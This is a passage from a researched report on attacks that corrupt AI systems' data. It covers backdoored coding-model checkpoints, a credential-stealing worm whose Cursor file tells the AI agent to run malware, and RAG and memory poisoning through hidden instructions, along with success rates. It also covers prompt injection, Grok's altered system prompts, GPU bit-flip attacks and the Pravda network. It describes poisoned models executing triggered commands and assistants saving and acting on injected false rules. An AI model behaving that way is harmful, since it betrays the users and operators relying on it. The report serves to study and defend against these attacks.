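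They started with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and added poisoned versions of some of them. For each poisoned version they also added a clean copy without the trigger, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and not to the surrounding task. *Homeopathic Learning* found a similar benefit from closely matching clean examples. The researchers state the poison rate, ρ, as a fraction of the original clean tasks. With one clean copy for each poisoned example, the poisoned share of the whole training set is:

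share = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A poison rate of 50% therefore means that a quarter of the training examples were poisoned, or about 1,200 of 4,800.

The researchers planted the trigger in five well-known GitHub projects that were not in the training data. At poison rates of 10% or less, the attack they tried never worked in these projects. At 25%, the three attacks succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the command, and at 50% they succeeded in 84% to 95%. On tasks similar to the training data, they succeeded in at least 86% of trials at poison rates of both 25% and 50%.

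This gap suggests that an attacker may need more poisoned data than the small amounts reported in *Malice in Agentland*. Boisvert and colleagues mostly tested their poisoned agents on new tasks from the same kind of store or website the agents had trained on. The two experiments differ in other ways, including their models and triggers, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an attacker who publishes a whole model can poison as much of the training data as they like, so a high threshold matters much less to them than to someone who can add only a few traces.

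Current coding models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the poisoned examples this reasoning mentioned the trigger and the attacker's command. When Syros and colleagues left out these mentions, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84% to zero for the 9-billion-parameter model. Anyone who read the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, though few users are likely to read all of it.

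Poisoning also made the models worse at coding, which might put people off downloading them. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks was meant to fix this. Syros and colleagues conclude that it recovered most or all of the loss, but their results for the larger model are less favourable:

| Model and test | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
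| 4 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The larger model's scores look much better in a second set of figures, which leaves out the tasks on which it ran out of time. That scoring is generous, because poisoning had made the model slower. The smaller model scored higher than the original on one of the two tests, so a poisoned model can be an improvement in some respects. The backdoor survived the extra training almost unchanged in both models.

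The attacker can't choose which harness a victim will use. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the attack worked 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. The same attack, unchanged, worked 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, an open-source harness, but only 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

### Malicious files and learned behaviour

Ordinary malware in a model file is code that runs when someone loads the model. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, allow this, and attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to public hubs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes the response, which was to build scanners for such files and to adopt safetensors, a format without that weakness. These measures deal with code that runs on loading, which the backdoored checkpoints in *Kerkoporta* don't need. Their weights are only numbers, and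 the model itself writes the harmful command when it generates output.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as one that has "effectively learned a conditional instruction". ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* notes that people can inspect code but often treat datasets and weights as black boxes.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* goes further and argues that a conditional behaviour in the weights is indistinguishable from any other ability until the trigger appears. That is probably too strong, because some backdoors can be detected earlier. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, but that advanced AI agents could identify the edits as anomalous. A backdoor that comes from fine-tuning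 may be spread more widely through the weights and lack such anomalies. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique in a real attack.

Poisoned data can also take more work to clean up than a malicious package. A company can delete the package and install a clean version, although it still has to deal with whatever the package did before it was removed. If the company finds poisoned data, it has to work out which of its models trained on that data, then retrain them or go back to earlier copies.

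### How stolen credentials reached Microsoft's code

In spring 2026, attackers twice used intrusions to get malicious code into Microsoft's open-source software. The first attack, on 19 May, compromised durabletask, a Python package for managing long-running jobs. SANS Internet Storm Center put its downloads at roughly 417,000 a month.

The attacker had obtained a publishing token, which works like a password for uploading new versions to the Python Package Index. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* explains that the attacker built altered packages on their own computer and uploaded them directly, without breaking into the GitHub repository that holds the project's public source code. Someone who checked only that source code would have found nothing wrong. The attacker published three malicious versions within 35 minutes, each of which downloaded a program that stole cloud passwords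 and other credentials. Microsoft confirmed that the versions were gone about an hour and three quarters after the first one appeared.

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) traces the 5 June attack on durabletask's source repository to the contributor account involved in May. Someone used the account to add five files to the repository on GitHub. The accompanying note described a routine code change and was dated March 2020, but the update changed no source code. One file was a large credential-stealing program, and the other four were configuration files that made different coding tools run it.

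Three of these files configured Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor VS Code to start the program automatically when a developer opened the project. The fourth, for the AI code editor Cursor, contained a plain-English instruction for the AI agent to run the program as a required part of the project's setup. Developers could safely download the project, but opening it in one of these tools could expose their passwords to theft. The malware then used stolen access to publish more infected code, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. Researchers call it a worm because it spreads this way.

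It is unclear why the attacker still had access more than two weeks after the first attack. Kurmi suggests that nobody had fully replaced the contributor's credentials, or that the contributor had opened an infected project and had the new credentials stolen too. The attacker may instead have used another person's token and forged the contributor's name. All three explanations involve stolen credentials, and none requires a flaw in GitHub.

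The source of the original credentials is also unknown, but another attack in the same campaign suggests one possible source. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* reports that a stolen session cookie, a small file that keeps someone logged in, was available in underground markets for seven weeks before attackers used it to poison 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. The person who steals a credential may therefore have no connection to the person who later uses it. Tenable also notes that a group called TeamPCP published the code of Miasma's predecessor in May, so similarity between two attacks is weak evidence that the same people carried them out.

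Kurmi documents one malicious update to one repository in the June attack, after which GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds, apparently by an automatic process. Some of those may have been disabled as a precaution, but reports often give the size of the attack as 73 repositories. Goodin (2026), in the Ars Technica story *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer*, describes 73 packages that run the malware. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* was more careful, and said that the exact extent of the breach was unclear.

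### Did the attackers alter any models?

These accounts describe malware that stole credentials and spread. None of them reports an altered model or training dataset. One of the 73 disabled repositories held examples for fine-tuning language models, but Kurmi does not report that anyone had changed its contents.

The attackers changed some deployment data, in a narrow sense. The configuration files altered what the coding tools did at startup, and the file for Cursor was an instruction to Cursor's model. This counts as an integrity attack on those tools, but a shallow one, because the models' weights stayed the same and deleting the files would stop the behaviour.

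Both pieces of malware collected keys to cloud services, where AI developers commonly keep training data and saved models. An attacker with a stolen key that allowed writing could replace a dataset or checkpoint. The attack on durabletask would then be the prior intrusion, and the corrupted model might belong to a company that had only installed that Microsoft package.

AI developers and their customers are plausible victims of such an attack. Kurmi links the May malware to TeamPCP. According to Kurmi, the group's earlier targets included LiteLLM, a library that programs use to communicate with language models, and software packages from the French model developer Mistral AI. But an attack on those packages is not evidence that anyone changed Mistral's models.

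The absence of reports is only modestly reassuring. Investigators studied the malware and the public repositories, mostly within days of the attacks, and would not have seen a change to a dataset in a victim's private storage. However, thieves can sell credentials or use them at once, while poisoning a model takes more knowledge and may not benefit them for months. Ordinary criminals probably have little reason to do this, but an intelligence service that bought the same credentials might have one.

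Kurmi advised anyone who had opened an infected project to replace every credential on the computer. Replacing them locks the thief out but does not repair a dataset or model the thief has already altered. A company that trains models would also have to check its stored files against trusted fingerprints from before the theft.

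## How is a deployed system's data corrupted?

A company can install a sound model and still get corrupted answers, because the model relies on other data that keeps changing after installation. Suppose a travel agency gives its staff an assistant that searches the agency's documents and some travel websites, remembers each employee's preferences and follows a system prompt written by the agency's administrators. An attacker could alter the documents, websites, saved preferences or system prompt without changing the model's weights. The table lists the main kinds of deployment data, with a separate row for the copy of the model that a server holds in memory while the model runs.

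| Data | Who can normally change it | Does an outsider have to break in? | How long a change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | Owners of the web pages it covers, or employees who edit the documents | Not for the open web, but usually for a closed index | Until the document leaves the index | Delete the document and update the index |
| Stored memory | The user, and the assistant as it works | No | Until someone deletes the entry or the system overwrites it | Delete the entry |
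| System prompt | Administrators and engineers | Usually | Until the next edit | Restore an earlier version |
| Configuration files | Administrators, engineers and some of their software | Usually | Until the next edit | Restore an earlier version |
| Model files on the server | Engineers who deploy models, and the hosting provider's staff | Usually | Until someone replaces the file | Reinstall a trusted copy |
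| Model in the server's memory | Only the software that runs it | Not always, if customers share the hardware | Usually until the server reloads the model | Reload the model |

These remedies repair the data but don't undo what the system already did because of the corruption. If the assistant has sent a customer list to an attacker, the attacker will still have the list after the memory that caused the leak is deleted.

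### How a poisoned document changes an answer

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using documents from a retrieval index. A program called a retriever turns the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The system adds those documents to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them.

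A poisoned document therefore has to meet two conditions. The retriever must pick it, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives these conditions for an attacker who wants a particular answer to a particular question. The conditions can conflict. For example, a document that only repeated the question would match it very closely but give the model no answer to repeat.

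Zou and colleagues joined two pieces of text, one to meet each condition. Suppose the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The first piece can be the question itself, and the second a short passage describing Cook as OpenAI's CEO.

The attacker in their experiments could add texts to the index but could not read it or send questions to the model. In the harder version, where the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever, five texts per question produced the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions in one dataset, whose index held almost 2.7 million genuine texts. The size of the index gave little protection because the poisoned texts competed only with documents on the same subject. If a retriever passes on five documents and the attacker wrote all five, the model receives none of the genuine texts.

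A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses only one poisoned text per question. The model will probably receive correct texts too, so the poisoned text describes them as out of date. For the question "What century do we live in?", it says that many outdated sources wrongly give the 21st century and that the latest data confirms the 19th. This simple version didn't work for related questions, so the researchers also used a language model to write false background knowledge that would cover them.

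An attacker can do damage even if the model doesn't rely on what the planted document says. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines pages that displace legitimate evidence from the retrieved documents. The model may then answer badly because it never received the right document.

### Do these attacks work on realistic systems?

The high success rates came mostly from simple systems that stored each text exactly as the attacker wrote it. Real systems often process documents first, and *Confundo* (2026) found that even slight rephrasing could halve the effect of an attack.

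*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two common steps, chunking and reranking. Chunking cuts documents into short passages before indexing. In reranking, a second model compares each retrieved passage with the question more carefully and keeps only the best. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on the kind of questions Zou and colleagues used.

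| Attack | Retrieval only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| Nie and colleagues' own attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Chunking hurts the older attacks because it can separate the words that match the question from the words that carry the false answer. Nie and colleagues measured the loss by comparing the best passage with the whole document:

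signal retained = (similarity of the best passage to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

With 128-character passages, PoisonedRAG's median score was 0.32, well below the roughly 0.70 at which rerankers reliably kept a passage. The paper's own attack scored 0.81. It puts the question's subject and the false answer together in every passage, then adjusts the wording to suit many possible chunk sizes and a substitute reranker. Its success rate fell to 55.8% when the substitute reranker was left out of this process.

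The assumed attacker could add or change a limited number of documents and did not know the victim's exact chunk sizes, but had openly available models of the same type as the victim's. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that uses standard components, but less so for one with an unusual private system.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different safeguard, which adds keyword search to a retriever that otherwise relies on embeddings alone. On an index of 67,941 posts about computer security, this cut an attack's success rate from 38% of 50 attempts to zero. An attacker who prepared for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, at best slightly more often than the original attack had without keyword search. These figures count how often the retriever picked both of two planted documents, not how often the model then gave a wrong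 answer. On a Wikipedia index, none of 25 attempts worked under any setup.

A success rate for retrieval poisoning therefore means little without a description of the system and its documents. Chunking, reranking and keyword search stop attackers who ignore them but protect much less against those who plan for them.

### The open web and a company's own documents

Anyone with a website can add content to an index that covers the open web. In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain demonstrated this by publishing a blog post of invented facts on a personal website. The post presented Germain as a champion hot dog eater among technology journalists. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the claims as true. Germain, who told the story in Scientific American's *The BBC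 tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, did not break into any system.

The subject made the attack easy, because there were probably no genuine rankings of journalists by hot dogs eaten and the false page had little competition. It would be harder to plant a false answer to a question that thousands of reliable pages address. Propagandists still try to get their claims into chatbots' search results in much the same way.

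Gizmodo later found that Google's AI Overview no longer named Germain as a champion, and ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. It is unclear whether the companies had blocked the page or news about the hoax had displaced it, but neither would have required retraining a model.

A closed company index is harder to reach. Zou and colleagues give the example of an insider who could poison one, but an outsider would normally have to break in. If a handful of documents is enough to change an answer, the intruder may need only the password of one employee who can edit the shared folder.

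Some indexes that look closed also take in text from outside. If the travel agency indexes its customers' emails so that staff can search past complaints, anyone who emails the agency can add to the index. Unlike a search company, the agency can have its own systems record who added each document and when, and use that record to find everything else the same person or account changed.

### How assistants save false memories

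An assistant with stored memory keeps facts and preferences from one session and uses them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on this feature, describes the process with a short formula:

M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

Here M<sub>t</sub> is the memory after session t, τ<sub>t</sub> is the full record of that session, and U is the system's method for updating its memory. The record includes the web pages and tool results that the assistant read, as well as the user's words. If a page contains a false statement about the user, the update can save that statement to memory. The next session starts from the altered memory, even though the page is no longer open.

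Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested such an attack on six models in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to make the assistant save a chosen falsehood about its user in its memory. Some falsehoods were about the user's preferences or beliefs, such as liking a certain brand. Others were about how the assistant should act, such as always uploading exported files to a certain address. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and took no part in later conversations.

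An attack succeeded only if the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it in a later session and acted on it. The table gives results for four of the models. In these tests, each model chose what to save, but a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The last two columns are for tasks related to the false memory.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule about actions | Retrieved the rule later | Acted on the rule once retrieved |
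|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed most at the first stage. Pulipaka and colleagues report overall success rates ranging from 3% to 66% for actions and from 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs. Multiplying Claude Sonnet 4.6's three rates for actions gives about 4%, close to the lowest reported figure.

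GPT-5.5's 99.8% rate is partly due to its setup. The rate dropped when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's developers do. Having a separate program decide what to save also made the attack less effective against every model, and cut GPT-5.5's rate to 75%.

During unrelated tasks, the systems retrieved the planted false memories only 13% to 18% of the time. This may help the attacker, because a false rule about exported files can stay unnoticed for weeks until the user exports one.

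Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose the 25 from attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that such attacks can also work on real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new one would. In all the tests, the user had already given the assistant the malicious document, which a real attacker would first have to get someone to do.

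Developers can't easily solve the problem by having assistants save less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that an agent that saves and retrieves memories more readily performs better on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### Companies that planted recommendations

Ordinary businesses have already tried memory poisoning. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to make assistants remember a company favourably. The companies included health services, financial sites and one security vendor.

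The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Developers offered free software for making these buttons and advertised it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

These attacks required no intrusion, because a visitor's click delivered the request. The request arrived as if the visitor had typed it, so an assistant that distrusts instructions in web pages might still have followed it. They were still integrity attacks, because the buttons offered to summarise a page while concealing a lasting change.

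Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the recommendation. The company says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot.

Users of most assistants can open a settings page, read their saved memories and delete the ones they don't recognise, but they have to know to look. Even then, a false entry such as "prefers this travel insurer" might seem genuine to someone who once read about the insurer. Deletion may be less reliable in systems that merge memories, because a false statement could survive in a summary after the original entry is deleted.

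### Where prompt injection differs

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. Suppose a travel agent asks an AI assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to email the agency's booking list to a stranger. If the assistant follows them and the session then ends, the list has been leaked, but the agency's index, memory and settings are unchanged.

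If the hidden text makes the assistant save "this agency prefers our hotel", the attacker has used prompt injection (the delivery method) to poison the assistant's memory (the lasting result). An attacker can also poison stored data without any instructions, as Zou and colleagues did with texts that only made false claims. They argue that this is harder to detect than an injected command.

The distinction matters most after an attack. Closing the session ends a prompt injection that left nothing stored, whereas someone has to find and remove a false memory or document. How long a change lasts is a poor guide to how serious the attack was, since an assistant that can send files may do more harm in one session than a false memory does in a year. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's access, the system's freedom to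 act and the reach of the harm, all of which are separate from how long a change lasts.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt

An outsider normally can't edit a system prompt, but a company's own staff can. Three times in 2025, such an edit quickly changed the behavior of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Each time, xAI fixed the problem without retraining the model.

In February, users noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

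The second change came on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had altered the prompt to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI also said the change had bypassed its normal review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks on employees' edits and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub for public review.

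In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions by mistake, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to KEYT. The update was live for 16 hours.

If xAI's accounts are accurate, the July incident was an accident and only the May incident was clearly an integrity attack, since the company called that change unauthorised. The February incident is harder to classify, because it is unclear from Babuschkin's reported remarks whether the employee was allowed to make the edit.

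The May incident was probably insider misuse. xAI did not publicly identify who was responsible, but its promise of tighter controls on employees suggests it had found an insider rather than an intruder. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company itself, which had an interest in blaming a single employee or a faulty update instead of a decision by its managers.

Open prompts helped users catch the February change, but a published prompt lets outsiders check a system only if the system actually uses it. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found that the offending text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He concluded that the company's manual publishing process was inadequate and that it should publish each new prompt automatically.

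### Configuration and model files

Editing an assistant's configuration file can change its behaviour even if its instructions stay the same. The file may set which model the assistant uses, which documents it searches and which actions need a person's approval. If someone changed the travel agency's settings so that the assistant searched draft policies instead of approved ones, it would give wrong answers even though every document was genuine and the model was working normally.

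Administrators and engineers can usually edit these files, and so can some of the software they install. An outsider normally needs a stolen account or a software flaw. Tools that read settings from a downloaded project can be an exception, and the malicious files in Microsoft's repository reached coding agents this way. Companies that keep old versions of their settings can compare them and restore the right one.

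Replacing the model file on a server has the same effect as swapping the model before release, but may affect only one customer or data centre. The attacker needs write access to the storage from which the server loads its model, so the attack requires an insider, an intruder or someone with a stolen cloud key. The altered model survives a restart because the server loads the same file again. Checking the file against a trusted fingerprint each time the server loads it would expose this swap too.

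### Faults in a graphics card's memory

While a model runs, its weights sit in the memory of a graphics processor, or GPU. An attacker may be able to alter them there without access to the file that stores them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a row of cells. If a program reads certain rows often enough, charge can leak from cells in a neighbouring row and flip their bits. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer and had long known of it in ordinary computer memory.

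Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They flipped only eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format that the models used, a normal weight has the value:

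weight = ± 2<sup>e−15</sup> × (1 + f/1024)

The exponent e takes up five bits and the fraction f takes up ten. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can dominate the calculations that use it.

The experiment assumed that the attacker could run ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, that both parties' data was in the same part of its memory, and that error correction was off. A cloud customer who shares a GPU with other customers might have that access legitimately. The attack would then involve no prior intrusion, although it would still alter someone else's data without permission. The attack only broke the models. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which bit flips planted backdoors, but did not attempt this.

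A later attack, GPUBreach, can reduce a model's accuracy and also use corrupted GPU memory to take full control of the host computer (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker corrupts data first and gains the intrusion as a result, which reverses the usual order. Google paid the researchers $600 for reporting it, compared with as much as $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. heise online's *GPUBreach* takes this as a sign that the company did not consider the danger very great.

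Turning on error correction was the main recommended defence until researchers bypassed it too. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that their attack usually caused visible failures, such as forcing the card to reset every two hours. Twice, however, the error correction miscorrected three flipped bits and left no sign of a problem. The attack worked on four cards, all workstation models. Nvidia said the same method caused no flips on cards with HBM2e, a type of memory found in data-centre GPUs, so the results may not apply to the hardware that runs the largest models.

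An altered weight normally disappears when the server reloads the model from its file. Until then, checking the file would not reveal the error, because the file never changed. If the fault happens during training, the next saved copy of the model will include the wrong weight, and reloading that copy will bring it back.

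## Where do attacks on AI data overlap with information operations?

Information operations are coordinated efforts to shape what people believe by planting, amplifying or distorting information. Some are also integrity attacks on AI systems, and it can be hard to tell which. An attacker who flips bits in a graphics card is trying to break a model, whereas someone who publishes a false news story, often as part of an information operation, is usually trying to mislead people. A chatbot may still find the story and repeat it to its users.

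### How Hershkovitz separates poisoning from hacking and propaganda

In an April 2026 memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research institute, Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning differs from both hacking and propaganda. Cyber operations usually need access to protected systems, and influence operations usually need people to see persuasive content. Poisoning needs neither, because developers routinely collect public data, reuse open models and connect assistants to outside documents, bringing in the attacker's material themselves.

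Most cyber operations need access to a protected system, though flooding a website with traffic does not. The comparison is uneven because it compares a typical cyber operation with the easiest kind of poisoning. Hershkovitz's list of poisoning methods also includes dishonest employees, hacked model servers and spies placed in foreign laboratories. The memorandum's weaker claim, that poisoning does not always need a breach, is easier to defend.

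Ordinary data collection brings propaganda from public web pages into training data, but developers also filter out much of what they collect, and some look for propaganda specifically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed websites sanctioned under EU law and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

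### Is a chatbot's reader an exposed audience?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that poisoning needs no audience. An attacker who poisons a chatbot's answers about a war still needs people to ask about the war and believe the answers, much as a propagandist needs people to open a web page. Hershkovitz points out that users may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in an AI system's output, but they still read the false claim there.

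The chatbot's user may not see the context that would have made the claim look doubtful, such as an unfamiliar site name or a page full of badly translated headlines. But a chatbot can also supply context that the page left out. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

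Reaching people through an intermediary is also an old method, as when a newspaper reprints a planted rumour for readers who never saw the source. Hershkovitz accepts that poisoning has precursors, including ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia, networks of websites that link to each other to rise in search results, and coordinated forum posts that create a false impression of consensus.

The distinction between integrity attacks and information operations is much clearer for AI systems that act or classify without having to persuade anyone. Poisoning an image classifier so that it misses a certain kind of military vehicle, or putting a backdoor in a coding agent, is an integrity attack but not an information operation, because nobody has to read or believe a false story for it to work.

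Hershkovitz also describes a loop in which people take in a poisoned system's answers and repeat them, and later systems learn from what they repeat. That could happen, but it depends on people believing the answers, which is a reason to treat chatbot users as an audience.

### What counts as both

The table compares the two activities.

| | Information operation | Integrity attack on an AI system |
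|---|---|---|
| Target | What people believe | What the system does |
| Mechanism | People see or hear the material | The system learns from or retrieves the material, or the attacker alters its files |
| Intent | To persuade, confuse or discredit | To control the system's behaviour or make it work worse |
| Evidence of success | People who saw the material think or act differently from similar people who did not | The system behaves differently from a similar system without the material |

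Attacks on AI data overlap with information operations when someone tries to shape what people believe by deceptively changing data that an AI system uses. The number of articles published measures only effort, so it is not evidence that the attack or the information operation succeeded. A chatbot's false answer is not sufficient evidence either, since the chatbot might have given the same answer without the operation.

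A propaganda site written only for human readers is an information operation. If a crawler collects its pages, the developer gets biased data, but nobody has attacked the model. The site's owners would be attacking the model if they noticed the crawler and started writing pages for it.

A Wikipedia edit war is similar. Two groups of editors may fight over an article because they care what its readers think, and a training dataset may happen to include the worse version. Hershkovitz calls this "natural ingestion poisoning" and distinguishes it from edits made to influence a model. The term is unfortunate because "poisoning" normally implies that someone did it deliberately. An edit timed just before Wikipedia copies the article for its public snapshot would be much better evidence of an attack on AI data.

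Search-engine spam is harder to classify because the spammer deliberately deceives an automated system, but usually to reach people. A spammer who pushes false stories about an election up the rankings is running an information operation, unlike one who wants to sell shoes, and is also attacking the integrity of the search system if it relies on machine learning. When an AI assistant takes its sources from those rankings, the same spam can corrupt its answers without any extra work by the spammer.

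A developer cleaning a dataset may not care about these distinctions, since a false page does the same damage whatever its author wanted. Intent matters more for predicting how an operator will react to defenses. An operator targeting language models will probably rewrite the pages to get past a new filter, while one writing for people may never learn that the filter exists.

### The Pravda network

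The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, is the best-known case in which intent is disputed. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and describes several hundred sites that pass on content from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels.

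The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, say the network aims to influence the answers of AI models, not to reach human readers. Others call this tactic large language model (LLM) grooming.

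One argument for that view is that few people seem to read the sites. The German broadcaster DW cites NewsGuard's figure of about 1,000 monthly visitors for some of them, compared with more than 14.4 million visits for the Russian state channel RT. The American Sunlight Project's *Russian propaganda may be flooding AI models* (2025) adds that the sites are badly designed and their owners show no clear intention of building a readership. The group concludes that the network "may be aiming" at training data, a more cautious claim than NewsGuard's.

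Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is not a statement of the network's own plans.

The operators may have other reasons to run websites that nobody reads. Copying and translating articles automatically costs very little, and a contractor may be able to impress a client with the number of articles alone. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The network may well be aimed at language models, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial.

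### NewsGuard's test and the academic reply

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The testers put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it (infoDOCKET, 2025). This produced 450 answers.

The ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of responses, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

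Alyukov and colleagues, at the universities of Manchester and Bern and King's College London, got very different results in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions based on Kremlin claims. They put each question to four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

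They attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. Three of their questions concerned widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to these cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Five of the narrow questions came from NewsGuard's test.

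The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different kinds of prompts. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had spread, and two thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, some of them about claims that many news outlets had already debunked. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for including in its 33% some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Without the prompts and answers, outsiders can't tell how much those answers inflated the figure.

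The academic study's figures imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet Gemini never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did cite one, which is more than a quarter of all its answers. Data voids may explain why Copilot cited the network, but they don't explain where Gemini got its false claims. Gemini could have found them on other sites, learned them in training or guessed wrong. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out that the chatbots invented false claims, although they think it unlikely.

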